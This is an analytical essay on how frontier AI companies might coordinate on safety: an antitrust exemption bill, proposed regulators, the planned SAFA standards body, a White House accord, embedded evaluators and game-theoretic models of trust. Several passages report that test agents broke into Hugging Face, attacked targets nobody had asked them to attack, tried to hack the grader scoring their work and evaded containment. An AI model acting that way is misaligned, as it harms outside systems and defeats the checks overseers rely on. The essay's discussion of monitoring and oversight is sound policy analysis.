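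The exemptions have limits. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of its action had another purpose. That could be hard, since a pause that reduces a real danger may also help a company catch up with its rivals. A company that received information would need internal controls to stop staff from using it for other purposes. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a pause that was likely to increase the overall security risk, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

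The bill's exemption for sharing information expressly excludes price fixing, market division and boycotts. The bill does not repeat that list for agreements to delay AI. Companies still could not use a pause as cover for price fixing, because they would fail the test of purpose. But the omission might matter if companies that had agreed to pause also refused to deal with a developer that stayed outside a shared standard.

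The bill would not require any company to share, test or pause anything. It contains no safety standard and provides for no inspector. The Justice Department would have to keep companies' notices secret, so the public might not learn that companies had agreed to pause. European competition law, which Alaga and Schuett had identified as a separate obstacle, would still apply. In the two-company game, the bill could restore R to 4 by removing the legal risk. The trust needed would then fall back to 2/3, but no lower, because a company that paused while its rival carried on would lose as much as before.

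Google and several AI safety campaign groups endorsed the bill. No other frontier developer is on the sponsors' list of supporters. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the campaign groups, said companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent" about threats. That may be the bill's most immediate benefit, since it would show which companies the law had held back and which had not wanted to cooperate.

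The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)*. PolicyRisk's *S5105* showed no roll-call votes on it by late August. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* records that House members introduced a version the same day as the Senate's.

Its supporters also tried a faster route. The U.S. Senate's record shows that Schiff and Banks submitted an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the defence bill earlier in the year. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill*, reported that in November banks, utilities and other industries were asking Congress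 to extend through 2035 the protections of the older law on which the AI bill was modelled.

Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an exemption, and many favoured official guidance instead. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 the agencies asked for advice on replacing them, according to the American Action Forum's *AI Algorithmic Pricing and Information Exchanges*. CEI, a free-market research group, asked the agencies to cover AI safety in the new guidelines. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which explains how the department views a specific plan. Guidance is easier to revise than a law, but it would not stop a private plaintiff from suing.

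Another option is for a state government to allow AI companies to coordinate on safety. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that the companies could then do so without violating federal antitrust law.

A broader exemption would face more opposition. AI companies asked Congress and regulators for one that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term, as quoted in the headline, implies that the companies wanted to protect themselves from competition.

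### Three proposals for a referee

By July 2026, Amodei, Hassabis and Altman had all published proposals for outside checks on frontier AI. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reported that they agreed on independent testing before release and on a body that could limit access to models it judged too dangerous. They disagreed about how much power to give the government.

Amodei had previously favoured laws that made companies disclose their safety practices. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure was no longer enough, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI now posed serious risks to cybersecurity. He compared advanced models to aeroplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground if they are unsafe. Hassabis took FINRA, the American brokers' regulator, as his example, and Altman took the International Atomic Energy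 Agency (IAEA), which inspects countries' nuclear facilities.

| | Amodei: a federal agency | Hassabis: an industry body | Altman: an international forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | A government agency or private testers that it authorises; the government decides whether to block a model | A standards body under federal oversight | A US-led forum that certifies countries, companies and safety standards |
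| Who pays | Amodei does not specify | The industry | Axios gives no source of funding |
| How it compels a hold-out | The law requires tests, and the government can block or reverse a release | Reviews start as voluntary but could become a condition of selling models | It can restrict access to markets and frontier models |
| Trust needed between rivals | Little, if the agency is competent and fair | A great deal at first, less if reviews become compulsory | A great deal, since members must act together against a hold-out |

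The game shows why compulsion reduces the need for trust. Suppose a company that breaks a norm expects to lose x through fines or a blocked release. This lowers both T and P by x, and the trust needed to keep the norm becomes

(2 − x) / 3.

With an expected penalty of 1 for violations, a company needs to be only 1/3 sure that its rival will comply, instead of 2/3. With an expected penalty of 2, it needs no trust at all. The expected penalty is the actual penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so a referee that catches half of all violations would have to impose a penalty of 4 to remove the need for trust.

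Amodei's proposed agency could provide such a penalty from the start. Under his plan, models above a computing threshold would need independent tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could bring these dangers sooner. But companies would have to trust the government instead. Earlier that year, the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models. An agency that could block releases might give a hostile administration a stronger way to punish a company. Amodei would limit the agency's power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism.

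A power to reverse releases would also have limited use against open-weight models. An agency can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own computers, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The agency would have to act before the release and would have little control over a developer that published a model from abroad.

Hassabis's body could probably start sooner, because companies could join before Congress passed a law. Until then, though, it would depend on the same trust as any other voluntary agreement. A developer could stay outside and release its model while the members waited for their reviews. Compulsory reviews would remove that advantage in the American market.

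Of the three proposals, only Altman's is built around an international organisation. Its main threat is exclusion, which works best on countries and companies that need American models or customers. A Chinese developer with its own model and a large domestic market would lose less from exclusion. The threat also fails if one member keeps trading with an excluded country or company, so the members need to trust one another to enforce it.

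In June, OpenAI published a separate plan for the United States that would require companies to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a company could release its model if testing ran past a deadline. The plan also relies on tests for loss of control and self-improving AI that do not exist yet. An understaffed evaluator might therefore delay careful companies slightly without stopping a careless one.

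Altman, Musk and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark praised Hassabis's proposal. Their support suggests that the leaders could agree on a referee despite their personal distrust. It is less clear that they would still agree once the referee started to delay their own models.

### Should companies regulate one another?

A few months before Hassabis's proposal, the legal researcher Mark Thomas made the fullest argument for peer regulation, in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026). He argues that companies know far more about their models than officials do, and that legislation changes too slowly to keep up with AI. He would let the industry write and enforce its own rules, but only under a government agency that could overrule it.

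Under Thomas's proposal, Congress would require every developer above certain thresholds to join an industry body. The Frontier Model Forum would become that body, funded by members' fees, and its board would include a seat for each company alongside independent directors. Small changes to tests could take effect immediately, while larger ones would need public comment and the agency's approval. If a model exceeded a danger threshold for biological risk, its developer would have to run more tests and might have to add safeguards. A company that released the model anyway could face fines, a suspension of the model or, in extreme cases, a ban on operating.

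This differs from the forum's existing work because membership would be compulsory. The rules would cover every American frontier developer, so a careful company would lose less by following them. Because Congress would have authorised the arrangement, companies could also agree on standards without breaking antitrust law. The agency could sue to suspend a dangerous model if the industry body failed to act.

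Companies might still write weak rules for themselves. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other groups asked the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. Four signatories, including the Future of Life Institute and Encode AI, had also endorsed the Banks and Schiff bill. They were willing to let companies cooperate on safety but not decide what counted as safe. Thomas replies that companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process would at least let the public see and challenge their proposals. A formal process helps only if the agency has enough expertise to recognise a weak rule.

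Large companies might also write rules that keep small ones out. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to handle complicated certification, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. Khan similarly criticizes OpenAI's plan, calling its audits and tests a "tollbooth" for start-ups trying to reach the frontier. A $20 million compliance bill would add 1% to the cost of a $2 billion model, but 20% to the cost of a $100 million one.

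Thomas considers this less of a problem in AI than among small brokers, because frontier models already cost billions of dollars. That argument is good if the rules apply only to companies with budgets that large. It is weaker if Congress sets a fixed threshold for computing power, because cheaper chips would gradually bring smaller developers under rules designed for the largest ones. Regularly raising the threshold could prevent this, but existing members would have a reason to oppose it.

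Some rules could exclude competitors regardless of how much they cost to follow. A requirement that developers be able to withdraw a dangerous model would rule out open-weight releases. Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme would also stop participants from releasing frontier models openly. There is a real safety argument for such a rule, but the rule would also protect companies that sell access to closed models from free alternatives. An agency reviewing it would have to judge whether the danger justified the restriction, and much of the evidence would come from the companies that stood to gain.

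## The leading companies plan a common standards body, July to September 2026

By mid-July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each proposed a body to oversee frontier AI, with some role for the US government. By late September their companies were planning one together without the government. Pressure from employees, a series of security incidents and an essay by Amodei contributed to the joint plan.

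### Employees, incidents and an essay

In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. The signatures did not bind the employers, but they gave each company some evidence that its rivals would keep an agreement to slow down, because a chief executive who broke one would face staff who had publicly asked for restraint.

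That summer, a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Other companies, including Anthropic, had similar but less serious incidents.

Amodei wants every frontier developer to act as if the break-in had happened to it. Nuclear operators reached a similar view after Three Mile Island, when they saw that one badly run plant could ruin them all. Companies could more easily have dismissed the AI incident, which hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But it changed their incentives. A company that fears only its rivals' accidents has little reason to be careful itself. Once it has seen its own models misbehave, it also has to fear causing a disaster.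 That fear works like a fine for breaking a safety norm. If company A counts the added danger as a loss of 0.5 whenever it breaks the norm, the trust it needs in its rival falls from 2/3 to (2 − 0.5) / 3, or 1/2.

Some researchers thought the companies were doing far too little. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Days later Bilal Chughtai, formerly of Google DeepMind, wrote that AI could kill everyone and that time to prevent this might be running out.

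Amodei published his essay on September 12, between those two warnings, and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, which had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, if no better aligned than the ones involved, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This personal forecast goes far beyond anything the agents had done.

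He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He thought studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Both his argument and the benefit of slowing down in Gan's simulation depend on companies using the time for safety research.

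Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer accepts embedded evaluators. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked AI progress.
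3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that anyone complies.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and called on governments to require it of other companies. A company can take this step alone, without trusting its rivals, and doing so can build the trust needed for the second step. Amodei calls the first step the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Askell and colleagues made a similar suggestion in 2019, that two companies take turns opening up in small steps.

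### How the other leaders replied

*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman's reply from the same day, in which he agreed that pacing was needed and said that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. He called evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too. Reece, a software developer, observed that Altman and Amodei "don't agree on very much". Amodei had left OpenAI because he doubted its leaders' sincerity, so a promise that outsiders could check was worth more to him than another statement of good intentions.

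*Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right". Musk had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, but this time he promised nothing specific, and xAI's safety policy set no conditions for halting development. Hassabis also supported the call for a slowdown.

President Trump rejected it. He called warnings about AI "hoaxes" and a "sick conspiracy", argued that slowing down would give China an advantage, and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On September 17 Grech complained that neither Altman nor Musk had since defended the position they had just endorsed. Altman did so the following week at the UN Security Council, where he promised a slowdown at OpenAI and asked for national and international standards for frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

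### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The companies had begun to cooperate before Amodei's essay. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three had been holding talks, and OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that they were working together. The idea came from Hassabis's July proposal for a body like FINRA. On September 24 The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of the year or early in 2027.

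The companies would have preferred a body with federal oversight. The White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed new AI regulation. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting, gives this account. After the order stalled, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

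SAFA would have four main jobs:

- supporting tests by outsiders before companies deploy a model
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning the companies' existing voluntary promises into specific practices
- setting qualifications for independent auditors

The third job could matter a lot because companies use different definitions. OpenAI and Meta, for instance, use different baselines to decide when a model gives someone dangerous help with a weapon. A shared definition would let outsiders compare the two companies. It would also settle what counts as a violation, which the companies' policies often leave vague.

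None of SAFA's four jobs is to limit the speed of AI development, so it would carry out only the common standards, which are half of Amodei's second step. He acknowledges that some forms of coordination on pacing are legally difficult and will need government support.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run its own tests. CAISI, the government's AI testing body, already does some of this work, but some members doubted it had the resources to keep up with frontier models. If SAFA took over much of the testing, the developers would be paying the people who judged their models. Hassabis had proposed in July that industry should provide most of the money, because good testers and the computing power for large tests are expensive.

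Stan reported that the companies had not set out SAFA's enforcement powers. Without penalties, SAFA would at first resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme more than FINRA.

The group was also discussing possible leaders for the body, including Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and also advises CAISI. The group had not yet contacted some of these people, although 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reported that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Leaders from both parties might help SAFA outlast a change of government. Christiano's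 seat on the OpenAI Foundation board would be awkward for an adviser to a body that judged OpenAI.

As of early December, the companies do not appear to have launched SAFA or named its leaders. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the White House had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. That deadline makes one of SAFA's planned jobs, setting qualifications for auditors, more urgent. Unless someone sets them before then, each company will have to decide for itself who is fit to audit it.

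### The case for banding together

SAFA could put into practice the plan that Amodei described to Bloomberg in June, in which the more trustworthy companies act together to bring the rest into line. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The members trust one another enough to bear the cost of a common standard.
2. They control something that hold-outs need, such as customers, talent, market access or government support.
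3. Losing it would hurt a hold-out more than following the standard would.
4. The members can see who breaks the standard.

If all four are true, a company that holds out will be better off joining. If the first or the fourth is false, the group may break up. If the second or the third is false, the members can still follow their own standard, but everyone else can ignore it.

### Trust within the group

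Google, OpenAI and Anthropic trusted one another enough to discuss SAFA's functions and possible leaders. Altman's quick promise to accept embedded evaluators is further evidence of trust. But Amodei had called OpenAI's safeguards for military work "safety theater" only six months earlier, and Anthropic and OpenAI had failed in 2026 to complete a contract to test each other's models. Talking about a standards body also commits them to very little. Their trust will be tested when SAFA's rules delay one member's model while another member's goes on sale.

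The number of members also matters. At least five American companies build frontier models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Suppose n companies share a norm that works only if all of them keep it. If company A keeps the norm, it gets 4 when all its rivals keep it and 0 otherwise. If A breaks the norm, it gets 3 when all its rivals keep it and 2 otherwise. The payoffs are the same as in the two-company game, but A now has to rely on every rival. To keep the norm, it must still be at least 2/3 sure that all of them will too.

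If company A trusts each of its n − 1 rivals with probability p, and their decisions are independent, its confidence that it can trust all of them is pⁿ⁻¹. The table shows how this confidence changes with the number of companies.

| Companies, including A | A's confidence in all its rivals if it trusts each at 0.9 | Trust A needs in each rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.816 |
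| 4 | 0.73 | 0.874 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.904 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.922 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.956 |

Four companies can keep the norm if each is 90% sure of each rival. Adding a fifth company that is just as trustworthy lowers A's confidence that all its rivals will keep the norm to 66%, slightly below the two-thirds it needs, so A breaks the norm. With ten companies, A would have to be almost 96% sure of each rival. This is a good reason to begin with a small group. Three founders who are 90% sure of one another would be comfortably above the threshold, and they could admit others as they learned more about them.

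But a company that stays out of the agreement still competes with the members. Let d be what this competition costs each member when all the members keep the norm. The payoff for keeping it together falls from 4 to 4 − d, and the confidence that A needs rises to

2 / (3 − d).

Three members that trust one another at 0.9 can tolerate a d of about 0.53. Four can tolerate only about 0.26, but they leave fewer competitors outside, so d may also be lower. The best size for the group depends on the norm. A rule on reporting incidents burdens members little, and three of them could probably sustain it whatever Meta does. A pacing norm could give outsiders months of progress, so three companies may be too few to sustain it.

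These figures also assume that lapses are independent. In practice, one company's lapse may make others likelier, because it gives them an excuse and a stronger competitor. If the norm fails as soon as anyone breaks it, this makes no difference to A's confidence, since the first lapse has already done the damage. It matters for a norm that could otherwise survive a single lapse. With five companies, the chance that no more than one of A's four rivals breaks the norm is

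0.9⁴ + 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.95.

If one lapse always leads to another, the norm can no longer survive the first, and A's confidence falls back to 0.66.

The same chain reaction can discourage A from breaking the norm. If A expects its rivals to abandon the norm soon after it does, breaking it earns A about 2 instead of 3. The confidence A needs to keep the norm then falls from 2/3 to 1/2, so five companies that trust one another at 0.9 can keep it. For this to work, the others must notice a lapse quickly, but they must not mistake an innocent act for one, or the reaction will start by accident.

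Lapses can also share a cause, such as investors pressing every company for faster growth at the same time. If A's rivals always acted alike, its confidence in all of them would be 0.9, however many there were. A larger group would then be no harder to hold together, though it would collapse all at once.

### What hold-outs would lose

The second premise looks weakest for market access. Brokers need FINRA membership to do business with the public, but no law requires an AI company to belong to SAFA, so a company that didn't join could still sell its models to anyone.

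Customer demand could substitute for a legal requirement if enough buyers insisted on SAFA's approval, and a reliable certificate would at least give them something to ask for. Suppose a company outside SAFA makes $2 billion a year in profit from business customers, and following the standard would cost it $300 million a year in tests and delays. It would join if more than 15% of that profit depended on approval.

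Many researchers care about safety and may prefer to work for members, which gives the members some power over a company that refuses to join. But that company can pay people enough to set their doubts aside. Karpf (2026) mentions in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic's competitors offer leading engineers eight- or nine-figure salaries.

The companies could hardly offer government support in mid-September, when the president was calling their warnings a conspiracy. The White House accord of September 29 then advocated embedded evaluators across the industry. Government backing could give the members much more power over holdouts, but the government would control that backing and could withdraw it.

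The third premise, that exclusion hurts, does not yet hold for some of the most important outsiders. 李 reports that the working group expected Meta and many developers of open models to be outside SAFA's first round of assessments. SAFA might assess them later, if their models reached a capability threshold that it has yet to define. In the meantime they would lose nothing by staying out and would avoid the delays. Even if its models reached the threshold, Meta might not want to join, given Zuckerberg's opposition to the draft executive order. Musk has praised both Hassabis's proposal and Amodei's essay, but xAI is not one of the three companies planning the body.

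Starting this way is defensible because the most capable models probably pose the greatest new dangers, and a young organisation with few testers would have trouble assessing everybody. But open models are the hardest kind to deal with late, because nobody can recall the copies if SAFA later decides that a model crossed a threshold.

Chinese developers are harder to influence. They have a large market at home, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba signed the Seoul commitments. They want advanced American chips, but the US government controls access to those through its export rules. Amodei wants the United States to keep these controls while it seeks a safety agreement with China. Under that approach, a Chinese developer that followed every SAFA rule would still be unable to buy the chips, so the controls would give it less reason to adopt SAFA's standards.

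The third step of Amodei's plan leaves dealing with China to governments. In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting incidents, and Amodei welcomed it. A hotline could warn each side of an accident, but it would not slow AI development in either country.

### Whether members can see violations

The companies' current policies make it hard to tell when one of them has broken a norm. The Future of Life Institute judged in July that their safety frameworks had "weak teeth". Some had no numerical thresholds, no truly independent audits, or no clear rule about who makes the final decision. SAFA's planned work on specific practices, incident reports and auditors addresses much of this. If that work succeeds, the fourth premise will be easier to defend for SAFA's members than for the chemical companies, which graded themselves.

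Companies that stay out would be harder to monitor. Outsiders can test a hold-out's model after release, but they cannot see how the company trained it or what it uses internally. Members might then suspect that a hold-out had moved ahead, and speed up in response. The problem is worst for pacing, because much of the progress pacing is meant to limit happens inside companies before release. Embedded evaluators could check that progress at a company that let them in. If a company refused, members could not tell whether it had moved ahead or only wanted to protect its privacy.

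### The charge that the companies are forming a cartel

On September 13, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, attacked this kind of cooperation. He had accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that the real dispute was over who would write the rules, who could take part and whose interests the rules would protect.

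Gomez has an interest of his own, since Cohere competes with these companies and scored lowest of the twelve whose safety policies Stelling and colleagues assessed. But his charge still deserves an answer, because a cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit what they sell or to raise prices. If the leading companies slowed down together, customers would wait longer for better models, while each company saved money it would otherwise have spent racing the others. 李 also reports that some in the industry worry that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models, who might have little say in its standards.

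Supporters reply that the burden would fall on the leading companies. In August someone writing for Anthropic said on X, in a post that The Code archived, that the company tries to design proposals that slow frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. Anthropic had also favoured stricter tests for frontier models than for others. Its preferred version of pacing would limit the very best models and let developers that were catching up continue.

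A cartel that wanted only profits would be unlikely to choose such a scheme, because outsiders could take its members' customers. If the leaders are 12 months ahead and cut their speed by half while the followers continue at full speed, the followers gain half a month of progress every month and catch up in 24 months.

The reply is weaker once a follower has caught up, because SAFA could then apply the older companies' rules to the follower's models just as the follower became a serious competitor. The exemption therefore doesn't answer Gomez's question about who writes the rules. SAFA would also have no supervisor like the SEC, which stopped the brokers' association from shutting out firms with little capital. SAFA could answer part of the charge by giving smaller and open-model developers a vote on its standards and publishing its reasons for each threshold.

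Exempting the followers also weakens safety because, as in the 2013 race model, the leaders lose the advantage that allows them to be careful as the followers catch up. A pacing plan with this exemption may therefore become harder to keep every month. A plan that also bound the followers would last longer, but it would look more like a cartel.

### Huang's objection

Huang disputes the danger itself. At a conference in Los Angeles on September 14, he called the predictions "irresponsible" and said that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science". If he is right, the companies would be delaying useful products to prevent something that would never have happened. His company, Nvidia, sells chips to AI developers and would probably lose sales if they slowed down. That is a reason to examine his argument closely, but it does not refute it.

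Amodei's case for pacing starts from agents that had broken into a company's systems and from a fear of enormous damage to the internet, not only from the risk of human extinction. Huang's remarks do not address those break-ins. His position on the forecasts is stronger, because nobody can test in advance whether a more capable group of agents could take over the internet within a year.

Nvidia later signed a general statement alongside the companies that Huang had criticised. LaCasse reported in December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had all accepted the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for "responsible development" that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. Companies that disagree about slowing down can evidently still sign the same broad principles, so signing them is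 weak evidence that a company would accept a delay.

### Karpf's objection

Dave Karpf, writing for Tech Policy Press, accepts that competition is pushing companies towards a race to the bottom and thinks Amodei is sincere, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He says Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for everyone to slow down, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public. Karpf thinks all the proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly because other companies would have to adopt testing and auditing that it already had. He expects Anthropic to revise the proposals if they get in its way.

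Anthropic's February rewrite of its safety policy supports that last point. Its November decision to postpone training its next model is evidence against it, because the company had gone public by then and had shareholders to answer to. But one delay cannot show what Anthropic would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

Karpf also thinks that monitoring fails without government backing. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that banks put up with supervisors only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that if evaluators earn a fifth of what the employees beside them do, they will eventually apply to join them, and if they earn the same, the money will probably come from people who have invested in Anthropic. He compares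 the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

SAFA could reduce this problem by collecting fees from all its members and paying evaluators from a common fund, so that no company paid its own evaluators. The members would still control the size of the fund and could cut it if the evaluators became too strict. Other critics of self-regulation included Bill Gates and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' existing safety group, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by founding a new organisation, which may not solve the problem.

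In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) takes nearly the opposite view from Karpf. He thinks AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent bodies to set standards and audit them, rather than a regulator controlled by the White House. A president who calls AI risks a hoax could tell such a regulator to do nothing. Karpf would answer that a weak government is a reason to strengthen it. He points to Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

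Amodei agrees with Karpf on this more than Karpf acknowledges, since he asked governments to require embedded evaluators and said that parts of his second step would need government support. The companies turned to a private body after the White House's plan stalled. SAFA may be worth having until legislation is in place, provided its members do not use it to argue that no law is needed.

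## The White House accord and outside evaluators, September to December 2026

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the term President Trump now prefers for AI). The accord deals mainly with who should check a developer's safety work. The signers included Meta and xAI, which agreed to some outside checks even though they were not among the companies planning SAFA. Two weeks later, Anthropic went further and gave outside evaluators broad access to its internal systems.

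### Four layers of checks

The signatories were Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). They agreed that companies building frontier models should have four layers of checks.

| Layer | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from breaking into other systems |
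| A separate internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from everyone above and make sure the company acts on them |

The accord creates no legal duties, although its text allows for later laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as largely settled.

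Signing the accord required little of the six companies. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that they already had several of the practices in place. Two weeks before the signing, Huang had called predictions of an AI catastrophe "irresponsible," and he probably had not changed his mind. Existing controls had also failed, as when the model behind the Hugging Face break-in got around OpenAI's mechanism for keeping models under test off the open internet.

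The internal team, the auditor and the directors may all rely on what the company's monitoring records, so the four layers may not give the company four independent chances to catch a problem. Suppose monitoring misses a problem 20% of the time and each of the other three layers misses it half the time. If all four work independently, they all miss it 2.5% of the time (0.2 × 0.5³). If the other three see only what monitoring has flagged, all four miss it 20% of the time. An auditor is therefore most useful when it can examine training runs and question employees itself.

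The accord also does little by itself to build trust between rivals, because each company's auditor reports only to that company's board. Google, for example, learns nothing about OpenAI's conduct from OpenAI's audit. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to decide how much of the audit reports to share.

It is too early to say much about compliance. Hashim and colleagues reported that developers had until December 31 to hire external auditors, so a company without one in early December had not missed the deadline. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which, before the accord existed, had promised to admit embedded evaluators.

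### Who the evaluators are and what they can see

On September 18, Anthropic announced its first new partner, Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Faculty would test the safeguards on Anthropic's models, assess the models' alignment and try to make them misbehave. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators, unlike ordinary outside testers, can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how the company builds and releases it, and speak directly to employees. They can then judge whether Anthropic is keeping its safety commitments, look for risks it has overlooked, and report incidents.

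On October 15, Anthropic said it had begun giving a team of METR evaluators access similar to an employee's. The team's six members have company hardware, workspace and nearly the same use of internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company is working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

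EconoTimes's *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said good evaluations require expert evaluators and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

### Who controls and pays the evaluators

METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic can remove any non-public information from METR's reports. METR may say that Anthropic removed something and whether its findings depended on the removed information. This is a useful compromise, because readers at least know that they are missing evidence.

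There is no standard yet for what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report it, or how their work should be funded. METR is funded by donations and accepts access and tokens (units of model usage) from the companies it studies. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has some interest in AI selling well.

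Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR fails a stricter test of independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges argued that an accountant with ties that close to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit. SE Gyges also argued that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

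The point about authority is the hardest to answer. A bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor, but Anthropic made its commitment to METR on its own and could end it. Ending it would embarrass Anthropic, particularly because the company advertises the arrangement, and that would protect METR to some degree. The protection would be weakest when Anthropic had something to hide that would be more damaging than the embarrassment.

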